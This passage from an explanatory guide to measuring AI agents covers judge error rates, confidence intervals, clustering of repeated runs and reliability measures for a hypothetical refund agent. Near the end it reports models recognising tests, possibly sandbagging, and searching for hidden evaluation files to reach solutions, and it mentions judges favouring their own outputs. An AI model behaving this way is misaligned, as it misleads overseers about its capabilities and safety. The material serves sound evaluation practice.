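For the shop, this is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 1.3%. About 19 of the 1,500 runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 15 of them and misses four. It also flags about 30 of the 1,481 clean runs, so two thirds of its 45 flags are false. There are so many more clean runs than violations that a 2% error rate on the clean runs produces more false flags than correct ones.

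For the same reason, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 99% the estimated violation rate would be 2.5%, and with 97% it would be zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had the same problem when it used a model to judge whether items from different reviews of a paper were similar. The model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever the model labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. The same rule would set the shop's estimate to zero, because its 3% is below that threshold.

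To measure the two error rates, the shop has people label a set of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their labels with those verdicts. If the judge flags 40 of 50 runs that people labelled as violations, its sensitivity is 80%. If it leaves 196 of 200 clean runs unflagged, its specificity is 98%. Both rates are estimates from small samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With the labels above, it runs from 0% to 3.8%. Most of that width comes from having checked only 200 clean runs. The formula also treats all 1,500 runs as independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not.

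Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of. But violations are rare, and the shop's 1,500 runs probably contain fewer than 50. The shop would have to add violations from older versions or write some itself, and these may be easier or harder for the judge to detect.

With only 45 flags, it would be simpler for the shop to have somebody read them all and count the false ones. This would not find the four or so violations that the judge missed, and a random sample of 100 unflagged runs would most likely contain none of them. The shop could then report about 15 confirmed violations as a minimum and say that it does not know how many the judge missed.

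### When the correction misleads

The correction becomes riskier when the shop compares two agents, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He summarised each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The shop's judge would score 0.78. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, a corrected comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

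Differences of this kind could also arise if judges favour models like themselves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models rate news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and training a model to recognise its own writing strengthened the preference. The study used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the size of the effect may be different today. Still, a shop whose agent and judge come from the same company should check the judge especially carefully.

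Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before comparing the models. The shop would therefore label runs of both the old and the new version. If the judge is weak, a formula will not make its verdicts reliable, and the shop should rely on human labels or improve the judge.

### From scores to tables

Once the runs have scores, the software averages them. An average can hide a fault that would be obvious in the transcripts. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and compared each answer with the official record. On one reasoning test, all of the model Pythia's official answers were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers, and some earned points. A reader who saw only the official average could mistake the missing answers for poor reasoning.

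Faults in the tasks can also have a larger effect on measures that require repeated success, such as pass^5, because one unclear instruction can spoil a set of five runs. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had lowered the measured pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50%.

Two columns can also share a heading but contain different quantities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B in two ways from the same total error. They got 5.47 when they averaged over tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and 8.79 when they averaged over words. A table that took one figure from each method could show a large difference between two identical models.

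### The Evaluation Cards pipeline

Reuel and colleagues automated much of this process in Evaluation Cards. Their software takes in benchmark descriptions, model catalogues, and results in the Every Eval Ever format. It matches the different names for the same model or test, computes four signals about each result, and builds the pages that readers see.

The software places every score on a path with up to five levels:

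1. Family, a group of related benchmarks, such as SWE-bench.
2. Composite, an index that combines several benchmarks, such as the one from the company Artificial Analysis. Some results have no composite.
3. Benchmark, a particular set of tasks, such as Multi-SWE-bench.
4. Split, a part of the benchmark, such as its Python tasks.
5. Metric, the scoring rule, such as the share of tasks solved.

Each warning applies to a particular path. If testers left out the settings for the Python tasks, the warning applies to those tasks and not to every result with "SWE-bench" in its name. The four signals correspond to questions readers raised in interviews.

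| Signal | What the software checks | What it found in public results | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the settings needed for a rerun are present, such as temperature and maximum answer length | 96.5% of results lack at least one | Hardware and random seeds, which can also change a result |
| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields are filled for a benchmark | The median benchmark has 10.7% | Whether the test itself was any good |
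| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the result | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark have a single reporting party | False statements, since contributors describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | 94 of the 181 groups with several reporters do | Whether chance explains the difference |

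Agent results are the least reproducible. None of them included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run, so a buyer cannot tell from these records whether an agent failed a task or ran out of steps.

The comparability signal shows how much a score can depend on who reports it. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. However, the signal uses a fixed threshold of 5%, regardless of the number of tasks. If an agent that passes 85% of tasks takes two tests of 100 different tasks each, its two scores will differ by five points or more about a third of the time.

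Name matching can also create differences. The software lists two MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% and 61.8%, from different organisations. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can confuse benchmarks with ambiguous names. A comparability warning is therefore a reason to look at the two records, but it does not prove that either tester made a mistake.

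### Errors in generated text

The last step before publication is writing the text, which many teams will want a language model to do. A draft can contain mistakes even when every number is right. NIST has released a testbed that checks generated text against its sources in three ways, each of which would catch a different mistake in the shop's report. Faithfulness is whether the source supports the claim. "The agent broke a rule in 3% of runs" fails this check because the record contains only flags, most of which may be false. Completeness is whether the text gives the source's full message. A draft that reports 40 newly passed tasks but leaves out 28 newly failed ones fails this check. Sufficiency is whether the source is strong enough for the claim, and 300 simulated conversations with honest customers are not enough to call the agent safe.

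Language models are prone to this last mistake. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Typically, a result about the participants in one study becomes a general statement in the present tense.

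These models are more than a year old, and scientific papers differ from evaluation records. There does not yet seem to be a published study of how often machine-written evaluation reports contain errors. The closest evidence comes from Evaluation Cards, in which a language model writes benchmark descriptions from papers and repositories and the software then checks the facts. Reuel and colleagues note that this check covers accuracy but not completeness. A description can pass even if the model has left out the benchmark's main weakness.

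### Rules for a generated report

The following rules would prevent many of these errors, or at least make them easier to find.

- Insert numbers from the record. A program should copy 261 and 300 into the sentence, so that the language model never has a chance to change them. A person who knows the test should approve the conclusions, since a correct number can still support a wrong claim.
- Link each claim to its runs. "No severe violations" should lead to the 45 flagged transcripts and to the message in each that caused the flag. For a rate, the link should lead to the list of runs that counted and the rule that selected them.
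- Show missing data as missing. Until the shop has measured its judge, the entry for sensitivity should read "not measured". If the field is empty, a language model may fill it with something plausible.
- Name the model that wrote the text, with its version and prompt, and do the same for the judge. Readers can then see whether either comes from the same company as the agent, and the shop can find the affected reports if a version turns out to be faulty.
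- Have a person read every run that the judge calls severe, and a sample of the others. The shop's judge found no severe violations, but it may have rated a serious one as mild. NIST's AI centre stores its reviewers' labels so that it can use them again to check later versions of the judge.
- Keep the old record when correcting a result. Every Eval Ever does not allow changes to an accepted record, and contributors have to publish a correction or retraction instead. If the shop finds six tasks with wrong answers, it should rescore the runs, rebuild the report, and show the old and new pass rates with the reason for the change.

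## How uncertain a reported rate is

The refund shop's new version passed 261 of 300 tasks on the first run, but repeating the test would probably give a slightly different number. The agent can act differently on the same request, and the shop could have written 300 other equally reasonable tasks. A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The shop's report gives an interval of 83% to 90%. To use it, a reader has to know which true rate it refers to.

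### These tasks or similar ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two true rates. Benchmark accuracy is the average success an agent would have on the tasks in the test if testers could run them again and again. Generalised accuracy is its average success on all tasks like those in the test, including the ones nobody wrote.

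An engineer who wants to know whether an update broke any known cases needs benchmark accuracy. A buyer needs generalised accuracy, because real customers won't send the same 300 requests. The shop's interval of 83% to 90% is for generalised accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the reasoning behind such intervals by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population, so that testers can use the same statistics as a pollster who interviews 300 voters.

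Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because the choice of tasks adds random variation. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A leaderboard can correctly show that one model did better on the questions tested and still give little reason to expect that model to do better on others.

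Evaluation tasks are usually not a true random draw. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the most recent free problems from the programming site LeetCode, and they acknowledge that these are not a random sample from any population. The shop's staff based their tasks on last year's requests and may have picked the requests they remembered. The shop would come closer to a random draw if a program chose 300 of last year's requests at random and staff turned each one into a task.

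### Wilson's formula

For a share of successes, such as a pass rate, a good default is the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Here n is the number of tasks, p is the share passed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

In ISED's example of 83 correct answers out of 100, the centre is 0.818 and the half-width is 0.073, which gives the range of 74% to 89%. The centre is a little below 83% because the formula shifts every result towards 50%, more strongly when there are fewer tasks. If the model had answered 249 of 300 questions correctly, also 83%, the interval would be 78% to 87%.

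ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat of the test with different but similar questions. This is slightly too optimistic, because the interval is for the true rate, and the score on a repeat would also vary by chance. The score on a second set of 100 questions would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this approach for tests with many questions, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how it fails for tests with few. If an agent passes all 20 tasks of a test, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though 20 passes can't prove that the agent never fails. Wilson's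 formula gives 84% to 100% for the same result.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, the simple formula's 95% intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed results at random thousands of times and measures the spread, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson's intervals and a simple Bayesian method did well even on very small tests.

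They accept that the simple formula works when a test has thousands of questions. But testers often divide large benchmarks into topics and report a rate for each, so the samples are small again. The choice of formula hardly matters for the shop's 261 of 300, because the two results differ by about half a percentage point. It matters more for violation rates, which are close to zero.

### Comparing two versions

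The old version's interval is 78% to 87% and the new version's is 83% to 90%. These overlap, but the shop may still have good evidence of an improvement, even if the two tests were entirely separate. If each score has a margin of 4 points either way, the intervals overlap until the scores are 8 points apart. But a false gap of that size would need bad luck for one agent and good luck for the other at the same time. The margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so a gap of 6 points is already good evidence.

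The shop can do better than this because both versions attempted the same tasks. A hard task tends to be hard for both, so much of the luck in choosing tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each task and then averaging, which statisticians call a paired comparison. On the shop's first runs, each task counts as a gain if only the new version passes, a loss if only the old version passes, and zero if they agree. With g gains and l losses among n tasks:

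difference = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error

The totals of 249 and 261 fix the difference at 12 tasks, or 4 points, but the interval depends on how many tasks changed.

| Analysis of the first runs | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As two separate tests | 4 points | −1.7 to 9.7 |
| Paired, with 13 gains and 1 loss | 4 points | 1.6 to 6.4 |
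| Paired, with 40 gains and 28 losses | 4 points | −1.4 to 9.4 |

With 13 gains and 1 loss, the interval excludes zero and the shop has good evidence that the new version is better on tasks like these. With 40 gains and 28 losses, two equally good versions could easily have produced the same result. A report that compares versions should therefore include the gains and losses as well as the two pass rates.

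Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals based on the bell curve are also too narrow in small tests, and only 14 of the shop's tasks changed in the better case. A simple check is to treat each change as a coin toss, since equally good versions would gain and lose tasks equally often. Fourteen tosses would split 13 to 1 or more unevenly about once in 550 tries, so the conclusion holds.

Paired comparisons can also change which model looks better when there are several tests. In Miller's invented example, one model leads another by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by about 3 points on both a coding test and a multilingual test. Counting wins would favour the second model, but only the first model's lead in mathematics is statistically significant. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the coding test has only 164 and the multilingual test repeats the same questions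 in several languages.

Testers can use the same statistics to check in advance whether a test is large enough. Under Miller's assumptions, they need about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With the shop's 300 tasks, they have the same chance of detecting a gain of about 3.4 points if only 5% of the results change between versions, as in the better case. If 23% change, the gain has to be about 7.7 points for them to have that chance.

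Even a clear overall gain does not show which tasks the new version has fixed. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, an agent based on GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks, or about 48, had a different outcome the second time. The shop's engineer should therefore look at the other runs of the 13 tasks that improved before counting them as fixed.

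### Five runs of one task

Using n = 1,500 in Wilson's formula is correct only if the 1,500 runs are independent. With 45 flagged runs, this gives a flag rate of 3% and an interval of 2.2% to 4.0%. But suppose all 45 flags come from nine tasks on which the agent breaks a rule every time. The four repeats of each task then add nothing to what the shop knows about how common such tasks are. The interval should be calculated from nine tasks out of 300, which gives 1.6% to 5.6%, more than twice as wide.

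Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The ICC is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. It is 1 if all runs of a task always agree, and 0 if tasks don't differ in difficulty at all. To get the right variance for generalised accuracy, testers multiply the variance from the pooled runs by the design effect:

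design effect = 1 + (runs per task − 1) × ICC

Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 problems five times with each of two prompts. The median ICC was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 4 and makes intervals twice as wide as they would be if every run were treated as independent. If the shop's agent behaved similarly, its 1,500 runs would contain as much information about new tasks as 377 independent runs.

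For benchmark accuracy, pooling makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. The tasks are fixed, so the only source of error is variation between runs of the same task. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for this purpose. The table applies their ICC to the shop, assuming that the new version also passes 87% of all 1,500 runs.

| Interval | Margin around 87% |
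|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, from five runs per task | ±0.9 points |
| All 1,500 runs pooled, which is wrong for both purposes | ±1.7 points |
| Generalised accuracy, from five runs per task | ±3.4 points |
| Generalised accuracy, from first runs only | ±3.8 points |

On Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to tell apart once the intervals were calculated correctly. Nobody could say with confidence which of the top three models was best at this kind of problem.

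Clustering also occurs when different tasks share material. The reading test DROP has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The shop would have a similar problem if its staff had written ten variants of each of 30 real requests.

Running each task more times can improve precision only modestly. In the table, going from one run to five narrows the margin from 3.8 to 3.4 points. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, endless repetition would make the interval 42% narrower. Zhou and colleagues estimated a maximum reduction of only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repetition had little variation to average out because, on about four fifths of the problems, the models either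 passed all five runs or failed all five.

The coding models that Zhou and colleagues tested wrote each program in a single reply at a low temperature, so agents could vary more from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this variation with the ICC, and lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors, timeouts and retry rules among its causes. Still, the ComponentBench figures for GPT-5 mini imply an ICC of roughly 0.65, within the range that Zhou and colleagues found.

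Adding a task improves precision more than adding a run, but it also costs more. On Zhou and colleagues' data, the most efficient number of runs per task is about 0.53 × √(cost of a task / cost of a run). If the shop spends 30 euros to write and check a task and 50 cents to run it, that is about four runs per task. Two or three are enough to estimate the ICC, but a tester may want more for the separate purpose of measuring reliability.

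### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend another way to handle differences between tasks, which is to estimate the difficulty of each one. They use generalised linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on its ability and on how easy the question is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness of the question

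An average question has an easiness of zero. A model with an ability of 2 would answer it correctly 88% of the time, and would answer a question with an easiness of −2 correctly half the time. Software estimates the abilities of all the models and the spread of question easiness together. Testers can then calculate how well each model would do on new questions with the same spread.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower because the method makes more assumptions, for example about the shape of the spread. A test with many trivial tasks and a few impossible ones could violate such an assumption, making the interval unreliable. NIST adds that there are some ways to check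 the statistical models' assumptions.

The method also shows how a model fails. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were fairly consistent on any one table question, but some table questions were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each. If the refund agent's failures looked like the table results, an engineer could search for the kinds of request it gets wrong, but if they looked like the fallacy results, the agent would sometimes fail on almost any request.

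Estimates of difficulty can also expose faulty tasks. A task that turns out far harder than its author intended may have a wrong answer in the key, so somebody should check it. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The shop would gain less from this method than NIST did, because it has only two versions of one agent with which to estimate the difficulty of 300 tasks. The study does not show how well the method works for agents, because its three benchmarks consist of questions.

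### No severe violations in 1,500 runs

The judge flagged no severe violation in the shop's 1,500 runs, but the true rate could still be above zero. If severe violations occur at a rate r and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

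For 1,500 independent runs the limit is 0.2%. If the five runs of a task always agree on whether a severe violation occurs, the shop has only 300 independent observations and the limit is 1%. The truth is probably somewhere between, but with no severe violations to examine, the shop cannot estimate how strongly they cluster. The cautious choice for new requests is 1%. (Wilson's formula gives slightly higher limits, 0.26% and 1.3%, mainly because it also allows for errors in the other direction.)

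*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying percentages like these by the number of requests. At 10,000 requests a day, even a rate of 0.2% means 20 severe violations a day, and a rate of 1% means 100. The shop's test does not show that any of these violations will happen, but it cannot rule them out. The result also depends on the definition of failure. The same paper repeats its calculation with three definitions, ranging from harmful answers alone to a broad definition that also includes gibberish. The shop should therefore state what it counts as severe.

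The upper limit reflects how little evidence there is and is not a forecast. If only 30 of the 300 tasks involve gift cards, the limit for gift cards is about 10%, even if the agent handles all 30 correctly. Drug regulators get similarly odd results when a side effect that nobody has seen seems more common than it is.

A count of zero also means little if the search was not careful. When reviewers read that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. If the shop's judge detects only 80% of severe violations, both limits rise by a quarter.

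The shop could lower the limit by testing more, but bringing it down to one severe violation a day, or 0.01% of requests, would take 30,000 independent runs with no severe violations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a comparison of a model before and after extra training. Typically, 2,000 runs of each version produced no failures, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had made failures rarer. A much larger number of runs showed that it had.

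The researchers propose avoiding most of those runs by partly reversing the training's effect on the model's output probabilities. This makes failures common enough to count, and the researchers then calculate the original model's failure rate from the result. The estimate depends on that calculation. A shop that rents a commercial model probably could not adjust it in this way, but it could write tasks that make severe violations more likely, such as requests from customers who claim to be somebody else. The failure rate on these tasks would not apply to ordinary requests, but a single failure would reveal a fault that had not appeared in the other 1,500 runs.

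### What no interval covers

These intervals measure only chance variation, either in the choice of tasks or in the agent's behaviour from run to run. A fault that affects every run the same way, such as a consistent error by the judge, can shift the rate without widening the interval. The intervals also don't account for changes that may occur in the model or its users after the test. Four other problems arise in the test itself.

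Weak elicitation means the testers did not get the model's best performance, perhaps because of a poor prompt or harness. Repairs to the test and a less restrictive harness raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 95%, far more than chance could explain. In a test of dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. Testers can reduce the problem by trying several harnesses and reporting how much the score depends on the harness.

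Test data is contaminated if the model saw it in training, and this makes the model look more capable than it is. ISED suggests using withheld tasks as a control. Suppose a model passes 190 of 200 published tasks but only 160 of 200 withheld ones. The gap is 15 points, with an interval of about 9 to 21, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the testers decided at random which tasks to publish, contamination is the most likely explanation. NIST has begun to test models entirely on data that their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026.

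More runs can't make up for unrealistic tasks. If the shop wrote 30,000 more conversations with honest customers, the margin of error on its pass rate would shrink to about 0.4 percentage points, but the shop would still not know how the agent handles fraud.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because testers may not notice it. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also considers it possible that models "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities. A person could instruct a model to do this, or the model could do it unprompted, for example to improve its chances of release. Kumari's article gives no figure for how often models recognise tests or sandbag, and Anthropic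 concedes that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect.

Kumari also describes OpenAI's account of an internal cybersecurity test in which models tried to access the solutions. During an earlier training run, a model had searched for hidden files and evaluation code. OpenAI does not explicitly conclude that the models knew they were being tested. Its account is stronger evidence that models will exploit a test than that they behave well because they recognise they are in one.

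Suppose the shop's agent recognises the test in half of its runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other 750 runs are then informative, and the upper limit for severe violations doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, if the runs are independent. If the agent recognises the test every time, the shop can learn nothing from the absence of severe violations about how the agent will treat real customers, however many runs the shop makes.

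Anthropic responds by making its tests more realistic, with scenarios based on real internal transcripts, and by monitoring models in use, so that its safety case does not depend on tests alone. The shop could similarly have staff review a random sample of live refunds with the rubric from the test. If violations were much more common there, the shop would know that its 3% was too low for live requests. This would not prove that the agent had recognised the test, because real customers also differ from simulated ones.

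## Reliability and safety measures, and combining them into one score

A buyer needs to know whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. Even a precise pass rate doesn't show these things. Researchers measure them separately, and a report can list the results side by side or combine them into one score.

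### Two agents with the same pass rate

Imagine two agents that each succeed in 87% of their runs on the shop's 300 tasks. The steady agent always fails the same 39 tasks and always passes the other 261. The erratic agent has an 87% chance of passing any task on any run. If each agent attempts every task five times, the results should look roughly like this:

| Passes in five runs | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
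|---|---|---|
| 5 | 261 tasks | 150 tasks |
| 4 | 0 | 112 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0 | 39 | Almost certainly none |

Pass^k, the chance of passing all k runs of a task, separates the two. If p is the chance of passing a particular task, then:

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

The steady agent scores 1 on 261 tasks and 0 on the other 39, so its pass^5 is 87%. The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

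Testers can also use the five runs to estimate pass^k for a smaller k. If an agent passes a task four times out of five, both runs pass in six of the ten possible pairs, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2. Squaring the pass rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's runs of a task agree, whether they pass or fail:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

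A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.74², or about 0.55.

Testers have to estimate p from a few runs, and this makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's estimated consistency would average about 0.64. An agent that passes every task half the time has a true consistency of 0, but its estimate would average 0.2. For K runs per task, testers can correct the estimate:

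corrected consistency = (K × estimate − 1) / (K − 1)

The correction doesn't change the ranking of agents that had the same number of runs, but it matters when one tester uses three runs and another uses ten.

The steady agent is usually easier to work with because an engineer can study its 39 failures and the shop can send requests of those kinds to staff. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count an agent as behaving reliably if it noticed that its reasoning was incomplete and passed the case to a person. But the erratic agent has an advantage if a program can detect a failed run and the failure does no lasting damage, such as paying the wrong customer. The shop could then let it try again, and 98% of requests would succeed within two attempts, whereas the steady agent would fail the same requests again.

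### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be fatal.

| Dimension | Measure | How testers compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
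| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps that testers would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's, averaged over pairs of runs |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the typical variation in cost, time and so on, relative to the mean |
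| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Among all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the success had the higher confidence |
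| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the runs it passes from the runs it fails. If an agent that handles refunds passes 87% of its runs and reports 87% confidence after every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help staff choose which refunds to check. The Brier score covers both properties, but this agent would still get 0.89 when the score is subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, mainly because it seldom fails.

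The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran at a temperature of zero where the developer allowed it. They attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that general assistants answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

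Reliability rose much less than accuracy overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. The models became better calibrated, but on GAIA they became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to take similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their use of computing power varied widely.

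### How far the result goes

The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness each. Its small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model passed 20 of the 26 airline tasks on the first run, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate would be 58% to 89%. A language model judged the violations, so the safety results could include false flags like those in the shop's test.

Some of the stress tests may also have been too easy. The software was set to make 20% of tool calls fail, but the published pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time. If the experiments followed this code, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent, which could help explain why most models scored close to 1 on tool faults. One published rewording made its task easier by naming Paris, where the original question asked for the population of the capital of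 the country with the Eiffel Tower.

The researchers describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the measures still partly depend on it. If all tasks are equally hard, an agent has an outcome consistency of 0.16 at both 30% and 70% accuracy, and 0.88 at 97%. How much reliability rises as an agent improves therefore depends partly on its starting accuracy. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a model that fails most tasks every time gets a high consistency score. The researchers suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

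These problems make it hard to say exactly how far reliability lags behind accuracy, but they don't undermine the simpler finding that models which can solve a task often fail to solve it every time. Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that better models will become reliable anyway. A perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

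### Counting violations

A violation rate depends on what the testers count. In August 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The share of runs affected, which suggests how often to expect trouble, is 8%, with an interval of about 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The average was 0.16 actions per run, but this does not mean that 16% of runs contained one, because the affected runs averaged almost two actions each.

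The shop has a similar choice. It could report that the judge flagged 3% of runs, or report the share of tasks with at least one flagged run. That share would be 3% if the flagged runs all come from nine tasks, and 15% if they come from 45. A developer who wants a low figure could choose the unit after seeing the results.

Sometimes the best denominator for a violation rate is the number of opportunities to break the rule. If an agent skipped a required identity check in 15 of 1,500 runs, but only 150 of those runs required one, it failed in 1% of all runs and 10% of the runs where it could have failed. Run length also matters, because an agent that takes 40 actions has more chances to break a rule than one that takes ten.

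Pan and colleagues apply this point to incidents after release. A hundred reported incidents could come from a thousand uses or a billion, so nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how much the system was used. They want incident registries to publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls. Without such figures, they use incident reports to study causes but not to estimate rates.

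Testers also need to define a violation before they can count it. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and attempts by customers to get round the policy. A violation need not cause harm. In one of their examples, an airline agent skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the right person, but a thief who guessed the reference could also have got through.

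OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes separate tests for agents that get round restrictions, mislead users, take destructive or otherwise improper actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Separate counts are useful because an engineer would fix a lie about a failed task differently from an excessive permission. OpenAI also found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. These results give some support for using violation rates to compare models, but they are also a reason not to treat those rates as forecasts of real use.

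### Severity

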